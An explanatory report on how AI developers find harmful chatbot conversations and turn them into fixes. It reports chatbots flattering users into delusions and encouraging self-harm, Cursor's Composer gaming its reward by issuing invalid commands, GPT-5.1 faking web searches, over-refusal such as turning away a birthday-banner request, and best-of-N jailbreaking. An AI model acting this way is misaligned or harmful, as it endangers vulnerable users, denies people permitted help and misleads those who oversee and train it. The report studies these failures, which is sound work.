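# How AI companies turn harmful chatbot conversations into fixes, and where the process fails

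## What is a harmful conversation, and what can a developer change afterwards?

Very large numbers of people talk to chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, and some of those conversations do harm. An incident is a conversation, or a group of similar ones, in which a chatbot in public use caused harm or could have caused it. For example, the chatbot may have encouraged a delusion, described a method of self-harm or helped someone plan an attack. When developers learn of an incident, they can retrain the model, change the software and rules around it, or go back to an earlier version.

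In an invented case, a warehouse worker who has slept four hours a night for two weeks asks a chatbot why the street lamp outside his flat flickers. The chatbot gives a sensible first answer, that the light sensor may be failing. He comes back the next night with timings of the flickers. By the fortieth message, the chatbot is converting them into letters and praising his eye for patterns that other people miss. Around the ninetieth, he writes that his sister thinks he is ill, and the chatbot replies that families often resist a discovery. Near message 140, he asks whether to stop taking his prescribed tablets because they seem to dull the signal, and the chatbot answers that he knows his own body best.

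This behaviour is usually called sycophancy, a bias towards pleasing users by agreeing with them. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates a user who weighs evidence exactly as probability theory requires, and finds that a sycophantic chatbot can lead even this user into a false belief. A chatbot that states only true facts can do this too, by selecting the ones that confirm what the user already suspects. So stopping the chatbot in the lamp case from making things up would not be enough.

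*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied 391,562 messages from the real chat logs of 19 users who reported psychological harm. The researchers used a language model to label the messages and checked a sample by hand. The chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5% of their messages. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. These users came forward because something had gone wrong, and most of their chats were with OpenAI's GPT-4o, so the figures can't be used to estimate how common such replies are in general.

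### Three kinds of incident

The model responded badly to the man with the street lamp, an ordinary user who broke no rules and didn't try to trick anyone. The developer needs to change how the model replies.

In cases of misuse, the user wants something harmful and tries to get it out of the model, sometimes with a jailbreak, a prompt written to make a model produce what it was trained to withhold. The developer can improve the model's refusals and can also act against the user. Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), people who break or circumvent the rules may lose access.

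In other incidents the company handles a warning sign badly. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account, human reviewers examined it, and the company banned the user. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote in a letter to Canada's AI minister that the company did not tell the police because it saw no "credible and imminent planning" of violence. About eight months later, according to the police allegations in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026), the account's owner killed eight people and injured about 25 in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge. She had also used a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public. The model's replies play no part in the events O'Leary's letter describes. OpenAI made its decision without hindsight, so "failure" may be the wrong word. If it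 was one, the fault lay in the threshold for calling the police, which retraining the chatbot would not have changed.

The categories overlap. Moore and colleagues found 82 messages in which users voiced violent thoughts about others, and some of the chatbots' replies encouraged them (the paper gives both 17% and a third as the share). A conversation like that calls for a better reply, and someone also has to decide whether another person is in danger.

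### How an assistant is made, and why it does not learn by itself

A chatbot begins as a base model, a very large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model is good at predicting the next word of a text. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of completing "Instead of turning left, she turned ___." A model with only this training can continue a text, but it has no settled way of answering a frightened user. Post-training gives it one, turning the text predictor into an assistant, and developers repeat this step for most updates.

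Post-training has two main parts, which OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes for ChatGPT. The first is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model further on example prompts paired with the replies it should give. For the lamp case, one example might be the conversation up to the message about the sister, followed by a reply that a psychiatrist wrote. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians wrote such replies, and shows how the model now answers a user who believes aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The reply acknowledges the fear, says plainly that no aircraft can do this, offers calming exercises and suggests talking to a doctor or a trusted friend.

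The second part is reinforcement learning. The model writes its own replies, an automated system scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring replies more likely. Each source of scores is called a reward signal. One might be a safety grader, a model that checks replies against written rules, and another might be users' thumbs-up ratings. These signals can conflict, since the warehouse worker would quite possibly have given the fortieth message a thumbs-up.

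Models also learn to score well in ways nobody intended. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes an example from Cursor, a company whose coding assistant runs on a model named Composer. Cursor's training system discarded any example in which Composer issued an invalid command. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because the discarded examples didn't receive a bad score. The engineers had to start counting invalid commands as failures.

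None of this happens while the man is typing. His messages do not change the model's weights. If the chatbot mentions his sister a week later, the application has stored a note about her and added it to the model's input. The model itself stays unchanged until someone retrains it, as the University of Sydney (2025) explains. In October 2026, Google Research's *The sleep framework* still described deployed models as "largely static". Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) explain in *Learning on the Job* that updates are infrequent because each one needs training infrastructure and a new round of evaluation and safety checks, and risks catastrophic forgetting, in which new training damages old abilities.

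People must therefore choose to include the lamp conversation in a later update, and they need permission to use it. ChatGPT users can opt out of having their conversations used for training, but according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, rating a reply after opting out may make the entire conversation available for training. Even with permission, somebody still has to recognise the conversation as a failure and work out what the reply should have been.

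Cursor's coding model, Composer, is the closest to an exception. Cursor turns users' reactions into reward signals and can release a retrained version as often as every five hours. But engineers still decide what counts as a reward, and each version goes through tests before release. Coding also offers an unusually clear signal, which is whether the user keeps the edit. There is no equally clear signal when a user is pleased with replies that are harming him.

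### What surrounds the model

A developer can change much of what the man experiences without changing the model's weights. One way is to edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that the developer places before every conversation. Anthropic's *System prompts* publishes the core version for the Claude apps, though some chats use other versions that the company keeps private. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), a version dated 9 November 2026, has a line that closely fits the lamp case: "Claude can validate the person's emotions without validating false beliefs."

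A safety classifier is a separate model that labels a message or a conversation as harmful or harmless. After a harmful label, the system may block the message, insert a reminder for the model to read (as with Claude), or route the message to a different model. BGR's *OpenAI Monitors ChatGPT Chats To Keep Everyone Safe* quotes an October 2025 notice in which OpenAI said it would route sensitive parts of conversations to GPT-5 Instant.

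Precision and recall measure how well a classifier works. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful conversations that the classifier flags. Suppose it flags 100 conversations, 60 of which are harmful. Its precision is 60%. If there were 80 harmful conversations in total, its recall is 75%. Lowering the threshold for flagging would catch more of the 20 it missed but also flag more harmless conversations.

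Some flagged cases go to human reviewers. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes trained staff who read a flagged message in context and dismiss it, ban the user or pass the case on for deeper investigation. Context matters because some risks show only over a long conversation. The question about the street lamp is harmless by itself, and so are most of the messages that follow it. The reviewers apply the company's usage rules on what users may do and its referral rules on when staff should contact the police.

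### What a developer can change

The table lists the main options. The speeds for pausing a feature and updating a classifier are estimates based on the work involved; the other speeds are based on cases with known dates.

| Change | What it alters | Rough speed | Typical side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt edit | Standing instructions in the developer's apps | Hours | Blunt rules that catch harmless requests |
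| Rollback | The whole model or configuration, which returns to an earlier version | About a day for OpenAI in April 2025 | Users lose whatever the newer version did better |
| Feature pause | Access to one function, for everyone or for one group | Hours to days after the decision | Harmless uses stop as well |
| Classifier update | Which messages the system blocks, reroutes or sends to reviewers | Hours for a new threshold, days to weeks for retraining | More false alarms, or more misses |
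| Fine-tuning | The weights, and with them replies on every subject | Weeks to months | Changes in behaviour that nobody wanted |
| New usage or referral rule | What users may do, and what staff do about a warning sign | Weeks to months | Less privacy, and limits on people with innocent reasons |

A system prompt edit is quick partly because it only changes text, but the wording can be clumsy. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) noticed long new copyright rules in the prompt for the model Claude Fable 5.1, within days of the news that two music publishers were suing Anthropic. He doubts that the timing was a coincidence. Under the new rules, Claude refuses a parent who wants a running blue hedgehog on a birthday banner, because that is Sonic. According to an automated summary that Willison published, the same revision dropped instructions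 against inviting users to keep talking, which were meant to discourage dependency. Unless training now discourages it instead, lonely users lost some protection in an edit that was mostly about copyright.

Moore and colleagues mention that Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters, took the blunter measure of ending open-ended roleplay for users under 18. Classifiers are more selective, but they make mistakes. Anthropic uses a filter that redirects some questions from its Fable models to a less capable model, and acknowledges that it sometimes catches harmless requests. The filter triggers in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

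Fine-tuning has the broadest effects, and they are the hardest to predict. The GPT-5 version of 3 October 2025, which OpenAI had retrained to respond better to users in distress, came seven weeks after the version of 15 August. Suppose a developer retrains its model on the lamp conversation. The new version might refuse to tell an electrician why street lamps flicker. This is over-refusal, which means declining a request that the model could safely answer, or burying the answer in warnings. The new version might also write duller fiction than before, which would be a regression, meaning a behaviour that gets worse after an update meant to improve something else. Or it might gently correct people who find messages in street lamps but still encourage people who find them in number plates. This would be a narrow fix, which works on the reported cases and close copies of them but not on other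 forms of the same problem.

Referring more users to the police has a different drawback, which is that staff report more private conversations to the authorities. Between the Tumbler Ridge ban and O'Leary's letter, OpenAI relaxed its referral criteria, so that a user need not have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary writes that the company would refer the same account today. Al-Sibai, writing for the news site Futurism, described public anger in 2025 when OpenAI disclosed that it referred users to the police. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no baseline for its referral count, which makes it hard to tell whether 200 is many or few.

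OpenAI tightened its rules again at the start of November 2026. ChatGPT will be able to end chats in which someone seems fixated on violence, and the company may pause an account after several such chats, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). Teenagers will get less information about weapons even when the question "appears harmless", according to Chen's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* (2026). This will also limit what a teenager can find out for a school essay.

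### From a report to a fix

Turning one bad conversation into a tested change takes six steps, and the last leads back to the first.

1. Detect. A classifier flags the lamp conversation, or the man's sister writes to the company.
2. Triage. Staff judge how serious the case is, whether anyone is in danger now, and whether other conversations show the same pattern.
3. Diagnose. Engineers look for the cause. A reward signal may favour agreement, the system prompt may lose its hold in long conversations, or stored notes may carry the delusion from one night to the next.
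4. Change. The developer picks one or more of the options in the table, perhaps a system prompt edit this week and fine-tuning later.
5. Test. The developer runs an offline evaluation, a test on a fixed or simulated set of conversations away from real users. A good set includes other delusions as well as the lamp, and some innocent questions about lamps.
6. Monitor. After release, staff watch production traffic, the conversations that real users have with the system, for a return of the problem or for new ones.

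OpenAI says it works on sensitive conversations in five steps. It defines the problem, measures it, checks its definitions with outside experts, makes the change and keeps measuring. This process starts from a type of harm and has no separate triage step, so it suits lasting repairs better than emergencies. Much of it relies on taxonomies, which are written guides that sort conversations into types and describe the wanted and unwanted replies for each.

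Even with a guide, graders find some replies hard to score. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbots using simulated delusional conversations, a research assistant noted that a single sentence in one GPT-5 reply both redirected the user and reinforced the delusion. The clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. A small difference in test scores between an old model and its replacement may therefore result as much from disagreement among graders as from the fix.

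## How do developers find harmful conversations among billions of messages?

The lamp conversation can lead to a fix only if someone at the company learns about it. The man might complain, a classifier might flag his messages, or a reviewer might open his account. A random sample of traffic might include his chat, or software that searches for new patterns might group it with similar ones. Each method misses a different kind of incident, and privacy terms limit what staff may do with the conversations they find.

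### Ratings and reports

A thumbs-down costs the company almost nothing to collect and records a person's judgement that a reply was bad. Companies also collect context with it. Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Gemini users who have turned off Keep Activity, the setting that saves chats to their activity history, still share their last 24 hours of chats when they submit feedback. Specially trained teams then review the material. In the lamp case, they would see the chats from the last night but none from the two weeks before it.

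But the man is unlikely to press the button because he enjoys the replies, as does a user who asks for help with an attack and gets it. The man's sister has good reason to complain, but she isn't the one using the chatbot. Refusals and factual mistakes annoy users immediately, so a developer that relied on ratings would probably hear a lot about over-refusal and very little about flattery.

### Classifiers and the arithmetic of rare harm

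A classifier can check every message, including those from satisfied users, but harmful messages are hard to pick out because they are so rare. In a hypothetical set of a million messages, 100 of them harmful, a classifier with 99% recall would catch about 99 of the harmful ones. The number of false alarms would depend on its false positive rate, which is the share of harmless messages it flags by mistake.

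| | 1% false positive rate | 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages flagged | 99 | 99 |
| Harmless messages flagged | 9,999 | about 1,000 |
| All flagged messages | about 10,100 | about 1,100 |
| Precision | about 1% | about 9% |

In general, precision is *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of messages that are harmful, *r* is the recall and *f* is the false positive rate. When *p* is tiny, precision depends mostly on *f*. Perfect recall would add one harmful message to those flagged, while cutting *f* by 90% would remove about 9,000 harmless ones.

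The invented rate of 100 in a million is realistic. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages, the same rate, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Messages that received a harmful reply from the chatbot would be rarer still.

If a reviewer needs two minutes per message, the team would spend about 337 hours finding 99 harmful messages at the 1% false positive rate, and about 37 hours at the 0.1% rate. False positives are a worse problem in training data. If engineers used all the messages flagged at the 1% rate as examples of danger without checking them, about 99 in every 100 examples would be harmless, and the model would learn to treat ordinary questions as emergencies.

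A second, slower classifier can recheck the flagged messages. If it also had 99% recall and a 1% false positive rate, and its mistakes were independent of the first classifier's, about half of the messages that both flagged would be harmful. In practice the mistakes are unlikely to be independent, since different models tend to misclassify the same messages.

Recall is also hard to verify. In the example, one harmful message remains among nearly 990,000 that the classifier let through. Staff who read 10,000 of those at random would have about a 1% chance of seeing it.

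In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) found a cheaper way to look for such misses at Anthropic. They had a Claude model score each conversation in a random sample from 1 to 5 for how concerning it seemed, grouped the conversations by topic, and looked for topics where the scores disagreed with the company's safety classifiers. The two agreed fairly well (a correlation of 0.71 across topics), but the classifiers often flagged advice on CVs, perhaps because CVs are full of personal details and Anthropic bans using Claude to track people. They also flagged harmless programming questions that touched on security, and combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons creatures.

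The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text. In one group of conversations about unconstrained roleplay with sensitive themes, they flagged only 31%. The researchers treated the Claude model's scores as correct, so this method can't reveal a mistake that both systems make. A missed flag also doesn't mean the user got a harmful reply, since the chatbot may have refused.

Classifiers that judge one exchange at a time miss some harm. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker rewords the same request hundreds of times until one version gets through. Any single version may look like a clumsy question. The harm in the lamp conversation is also hard to detect from a single exchange, though no attacker is involved.

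### Human review

Human reviewers can weigh context that a classifier misses, but they mostly see conversations that have already been flagged. OpenAI's review of the Tumbler Ridge account, for example, began with an automated flag. Reviewers who enforce usage rules are also looking for violations, so they may overlook the man with the street lamp, who has broken no rules.

Companies limit who may read a chat and why. OpenAI allows authorised staff and contractors to read content for four purposes: investigating abuse or a security incident, giving support, handling legal matters, and, unless the user has opted out, improving the models. Anthropic blocks access by default to business data covered by the retention rules for its most capable models. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation when, for example, automated systems have flagged it, and a log they cannot alter records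 each visit.

Google also uses reviewers to judge quality. They read a subset of Gemini chats, mark replies that are poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones, which Google uses to improve its models. This could help in the lamp case, because the reviewer is judging the chatbot's behaviour and not the user's. However, Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers. That protects the man's privacy, but a reviewer who reads one night's chat presumably can't look up what he wrote the week before.

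### How common is the problem?

A developer can also examine a sample of users' conversations, without waiting for a complaint or a flag, to learn whether an incident is isolated or one of thousands. In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how common three kinds of sensitive conversation were.

| What the conversations indicate | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
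| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% (explicit signs only) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs, including suicidal thoughts) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

0.15% of every 100 million weekly users is 150,000 people. The groups overlap, so the rows can't be added together. The table counts users who showed signs of distress or attachment, whether or not ChatGPT harmed them. Many of them may have received a good reply.

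OpenAI warned that the estimates "may change materially" as its taxonomies, methods and users' behaviour change. In the invented example, if the classifier's false positive rate were 1.01% instead of 1%, it would flag about 100 more harmless messages, as many as there are harmful ones in the whole million. An analyst who didn't know the rate was higher could report that the problem had doubled.

Very rare failures may not appear in a sample. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes replaying old conversations with new models and measuring how often real replies went wrong. The method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a random sample of a million has only about a 10% chance of containing at least one case.

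The sample also leaves out many users. In the paper behind the project, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They used only conversations from people who allowed their data to be used to improve the models. They excluded temporary chats, business traffic and any conversation with an attached file, so the man's chat would have been excluded if he had uploaded a photograph of the lamp. A language model labelled only the final reply in each conversation, which works better for detecting a single bad answer than a conversation that gradually becomes harmful over 140 messages.

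The same paper reports that, for a typical type of misbehaviour, the rate varied more during one model's time in service than between that model and the next. So if a weekly chart shows a rise in bad replies just after an update, that is weak evidence that the update caused it. Edits to the system prompt and other adjustments may explain part of the variation within a model's time in service.

### Searching for problems that nobody has named

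Developers can only build a classifier for behaviour they can define. No one could have built one to detect chatbots encouraging delusions before anyone had described that behaviour. Developers therefore also run automated audits, in which a language model reads large numbers of conversations and reports behaviour that doesn't fit any known category.

OpenAI's audit has identified one new form of misaligned behaviour so far, and only in hindsight. GPT-5.1 had a habit of using the web browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search, which the company calls calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues found that their audit would have caught this before release. They knew of no other significant new misaligned behaviour in the ChatGPT traffic they studied, and they acknowledge that one fairly common behaviour is limited evidence that the audit would find others. They expected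 it to detect new problems only above a rate of about 3 in 100,000.

Anthropic's tool for this purpose is Clio. It works in stages:

1. A language model summarises each conversation, for example by its topic, and leaves out private details.
2. Software converts the summaries into numbers that represent their meaning and groups similar ones into clusters.
3. A model writes a title and description for each cluster.
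4. The system sorts thousands of clusters into a hierarchy, which analysts explore on a map.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew, and it recovered those topics with 94% accuracy, against 5% for random guessing. They estimated that running it on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, which is cheap enough for a company to do often. Anthropic ran Clio after it gave Claude the ability to operate a computer in October 2024, and again before that year's US elections. Clio also exposed a network of accounts producing search-engine spam, whose conversations broke no rules individually but together showed coordinated abuse.

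Clio finds patterns across many conversations, so it isn't useful for finding a single extreme case. Hundreds of users decoding street lamps might form a strange new cluster, but one man's conversation might be grouped with ordinary ones about household electrics, particularly if the summary recorded the topic and not how the chatbot responded.

### Looking without reading

For general research, Clio discards clusters that come from too few accounts, and a model removes any cluster whose description still contains private information. An audit of 5,000 conversations found no private data in the final clusters, but nobody has proved mathematically that these precautions work. In *Research highlight*, a post on a blog about privacy research, Ted was "mildly surprised" that Anthropic hadn't used a provable method and pointed to *Cliopatra*, a paper on extracting private information from this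 kind of summary.

Google's researchers have built provable privacy protection using differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect the result of an analysis. A parameter called ε (epsilon) sets the limit. Adding or removing one person's data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most *e*^ε, or about 2.7 when ε is 1.

*A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* (Knop and Liu, 2025) describes Urania, a system that groups conversations, counts the keywords in each group and adds random noise to the counts. A language model then writes a summary from the keywords that remain, without access to the conversations. To test the system, the researchers tried to work out whether a particular sensitive conversation was in the data. Their attack scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against a simplified, non-private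 imitation of Clio, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The gap is modest, and the test didn't measure Clio itself. Urania's summaries covered fewer topics as the privacy setting became stricter.

Google uses a related system, but in its voice-recording app, Recorder. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) explains that a language model sorts the app's transcripts by topic inside secure hardware that Google's staff can't look into. Only the totals leave the hardware, with noise added.

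A company can use differential privacy to estimate how many people talk about secret signals, but not to find the man with the street lamp, because it is designed to hide individuals. Anthropic's safety team needs to find individuals, so it runs Clio without the minimum cluster size or the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results back to accounts. Anthropic doesn't ban anyone automatically on the basis of a cluster.

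### Which conversations may a developer use?

Finding a conversation doesn't give the developer permission to train on it. The table compares the consumer terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* is the main source for its terms.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ordinary chats | Yes, unless the user opts out | Yes, if the model improvement setting is on | Yes, while Keep Activity is on |
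| Temporary or incognito chats | No training; OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety | No training | No training; Google keeps them for 72 hours |
| Chats that the user rates or reports | Training possible on the whole conversation, even after opting out | Training possible; Anthropic keeps the data for 5 years | Training possible; Google keeps reviewed feedback and the related chats for up to 3 years |
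| Chats that the user deletes | Gone within 30 days, with exceptions for security, legal duties and data already stripped of identity | Gone from storage within 30 days, but up to 2 years if flagged | Google keeps chats that a human has reviewed for up to 3 years |

Anthropic used to train on consumer chats only if users opted in. It switched to training on them unless users opt out (Wheeler, 2025, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*). The change took effect on 8 October 2025, according to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*.

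Anthropic's treatment of flagged chats is less clear. On its retention page, Anthropic tells users who turn the setting off that it won't use their chats for future training. But its notice on model training lists chats "flagged for violating our Usage Policy" as a source of training data, alongside chats from users who opted in. If flagged chats are an exception to the opt-out, opting out could prevent Anthropic from training on the lamp conversation, in which the user did nothing wrong, but not on a request for a bomb recipe.

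Developers largely can't use conversations from business customers. By default, OpenAI doesn't train on data from its business products or its API, the interface through which other companies build on its models. It does keep logs of API use for up to 30 days to look for abuse. Some customers have a stricter agreement called zero data retention, under which the developer stores nothing after answering a request and so can't look for patterns across past requests.

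In June 2026 Anthropic ended this zero-retention arrangement for its most capable models and required 30 days of data retention for all customers. Within three months, it announced a system that stores the monitoring data in cloud infrastructure the customer controls (*Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, 2026). It also restored zero retention on two Fable models for eligible customers until the system was ready. The system had reached public beta by late November, according to Pogorelec's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026).

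OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar design. Automated systems look for patterns across a customer's requests, and OpenAI's staff learn only the category and severity of a problem. Staff may be able to decide whether to suspend an account from that information, but they can't work out what the model should have said. The incident therefore can't become a training example unless the customer chooses to share the conversation.

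Retention periods also mean that a family may report a conversation after the company has deleted it. Suppose the man had used temporary chats and his sister wrote to the company six weeks later. Google would normally have deleted the conversation after 72 hours, and OpenAI's copy would probably be gone too. The only remaining record might be screenshots on his phone.

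## What do public incident databases and outside reports add?

Even after a company deletes the lamp conversation, the man's sister can take her screenshots to a newspaper, a lawyer or a researcher. Once an account is public, it may also enter one of several databases of AI incidents. A developer can learn from these outside records about a kind of harm that its own classifiers aren't built to detect, but the records contain much less about what the developer did next.

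### How a case enters a database

The Responsible AI Collaborative, a nonprofit, runs the AI Incident Database (AIID). Anyone can submit a published source, such as a news article or a court filing, and human editors decide whether it describes a new incident or one already in the database. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to look for a specific event, an identifiable AI system that helped cause it, harm or a near miss, and adequate evidence. Editors don't rule on whether an allegation is true.

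The lamp case could qualify as an incident. Editors look for signs beyond a false or offensive reply, such as repeated harmful interaction, reliance on the advice or psychological injury. If the man stopped taking his tablets and his sister wrote about it online, her post could serve as the source, as long as editors could preserve or corroborate it. If the chatbot had told him to see a doctor and he had gone, there would be no incident, because a safeguard that works as designed doesn't count as a near miss. The database therefore lacks the successes that a developer would want to compare with the failures.

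The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, leaves nearly all of this work to software. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a daily process that begins with a news service, Event Registry, which groups articles about the same event. A small OpenAI model discards events that seem irrelevant. GPT-4o then sorts the rest, including any about GPT-4o itself, into incidents (where AI led to harm) and hazards (where it plausibly could). It also labels the individual articles, and the most common label is used. Another OpenAI model writes the title, summary and severity from three of the articles and checks for similar entries. The OECD does not independently verify the news reports.

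AIAAIC, an independent repository of AI incidents and controversies, also relies largely on news coverage. Its cases include algorithmic discrimination and deepfakes as well as chatbots.

The tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) uses a language model to classify the AIID's reports by severity, cause, type of risk and other attributes. It collects no cases of its own. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a test in which two experts classified the same 10 incidents. Their agreement on severity was only 0.31, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect, so any chart of how severe AI incidents have become depends on a judgement that experts often make differently. After the team rewrote some of its instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the experts' final answers at least as well as the experts had agreed with each other. But the team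 had refined the instructions on those same 10 incidents, and it plans a larger test.

The AI Incident Database had over 750 incidents in 2024, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). By mid-November 2026 its highest incident number was 1828, though this is not an exact total. The OECD monitor is about ten times as large. It had about 17,600 incidents and hazards in mid-September 2026, although another OECD count from the same week was about 17,000. The monitor's methodology page gives the average number of new entries per day as 10 in one place and 30 in another.

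Harmful chatbot conversations are hard to count in the AI Incident Database because its *Chatbots* tag also covers incidents such as a newspaper reporter using AI to invent quotations and a copyright dispute over song lyrics. Atherton (2026) gives a better idea in *AI Incident Roundup* by sorting the 148 incidents added from May to July 2026 by hand, with 11 placed under chatbots and interpersonal, self-harm or violence risks. At least eight of the 11 involve ChatGPT. One concerns an AI-generated video and, judging by its title, no chatbot.

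### One incident, field by field

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1192* (2025) is about Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose parents sued OpenAI after his suicide. The table lists the main fields of the record.

| Field | What it contains | What it reveals about a fix |
|---|---|---|
| Status | "Responded" | That somebody responded |
| Description | The alleged conversations and the lawsuit | Nothing |
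| Editor's notes | Dates of the first use, the death and the lawsuit | Nothing |
| Systems | ChatGPT and GPT-4o, without a version date | Nothing |
| Risk classification | "Overreliance and unsafe use", unintentional, after deployment | Nothing |
| Reports | Eight links, one of them to a statement by OpenAI | How OpenAI approaches lawsuits over mental health |

The AIID defines a response as any concrete action taken because of an incident, including litigation, so the word "Responded" doesn't establish that OpenAI fixed anything. Atherton and McGregor list "updating a model" as one possible response, so an editor could add a fix to the record if OpenAI published one for this case. The record has no separate field for the cause of the chatbot's replies, any change OpenAI made or the result of a test.

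Even the count of eight reports can mislead. Two are the same BBC article at different web addresses, and another, from *The Washington Post*, opens with a different child, a girl whose mother found her chat logs.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1253* is more informative. It covers the mental health crises that users and families have linked to ChatGPT, and for OpenAI's response it cites the October 2025 post about retraining the default model with clinicians' help. Readers can therefore find a named change through the database, but OpenAI had already published the information, and the same post is a main source for the scale of the problem. The update was to GPT-5, so it doesn't show how OpenAI corrected GPT-4o, the model Raine had used.

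The OECD monitor has at least two entries for Raine's death. *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Allegedly Contributes to Teen's Suicide* (2025) mentions plans for stronger safety measures in its summary. *ChatGPT Linked to Teen Suicide Prompts Calls for AI Safeguards in California* (2026) appeared eight months later, when Raine's mother was campaigning for new legislation. Neither summary names a change to a model. The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and later articles are likely to become separate events, according to its methodology page. The monitor could therefore count a death several times if it leads to a lawsuit, a hearing and a new law, but only once if it receives one day of coverage.

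### What the numbers can support

The AIID added 108 incidents from November 2025 to January 2026, as Atherton reported, and 148 from May to July, an increase of 37%. At least 15 of the later incidents came from Kosovo, where Atherton had noticed reports of manipulated media around an election and worked backwards through the local press. As a result, the later batch has more incidents from Kosovo than incidents worldwide involving chatbots and self-harm or violence. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

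The entry dates are also misleading. Eight of the 11 chatbot cases happened before August 2025 but entered the database roughly ten months or more later. Someone who plotted them by entry date would see a rise in harm in mid-2026, when OpenAI's newer models were in service, and might conclude that the October 2025 update had failed.

A rate also needs a denominator, such as the number of conversations where the same harm could have happened. OpenAI has estimated how many users show signs of suicidal intent, but nobody can work out from 11 published cases how many of those users received a harmful reply. Incident counts are no more reliable for comparing companies, because a company with more users will tend to have more incidents, and editors can more easily find English-language coverage of famous companies. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* also notes that the developer is unknown in almost half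 of reported incidents.

The OECD does use a denominator, the total amount of news about AI. It reports that incidents have recently received more coverage but make up a smaller share of all AI news. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* also tracks how coverage shifts between themes such as child safety and cyberattacks. These measures are useful for studying public attention, but a fall in the share might mean only that newspapers published more about other AI topics.

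A much larger collection contains few harmful conversations. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026) labelled 6,639 incidents to check a list of security risks from OWASP, a software-security organisation. Of these, 6,297 (95%) came from databases of software vulnerabilities and only 342 from AIAAIC. Many of the 342 concern deepfakes or discrimination, so even fewer must be chatbot conversations.

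The researchers used three language models to sort the incidents into 20 categories of risk. They checked 323 of the labels by hand to estimate precision, but all of those came from the vulnerability databases, so the precision for the AIAAIC cases is unknown. That uncertainty affects the ranking of misinformation, which came second in the incident data, largely because of the AIAAIC cases, but thirteenth in OWASP's survey of experts. Overall, the two rankings agreed only weakly (0.20, where 0 is chance, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57). Another 2,394 incidents fitted none of the categories, mostly because they described harm from AI without a vulnerability in a language model, and the lamp conversation might well have been one of them.

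Unlike the harm records, a security advisory usually states which versions of a program have the flaw and which version repairs it. CVE, the best-known catalogue of such flaws, was one of the models for the AIID. Engineers can normally locate a software flaw in the code, but they can't point to the line that made a chatbot praise a man's eye for patterns. A harm database could still record the model version, the type of change and the test that followed. Only the developer could supply those details, and AIID editors depend on what it chooses to publish.

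The databases are better at showing that a type of harm exists and that the public knew about it by a certain date. Both are useful to a developer. One detailed case of a chatbot encouraging someone to stop taking medication would justify searching the developer's own traffic, even if the news article quoted only a few lines of the chat.

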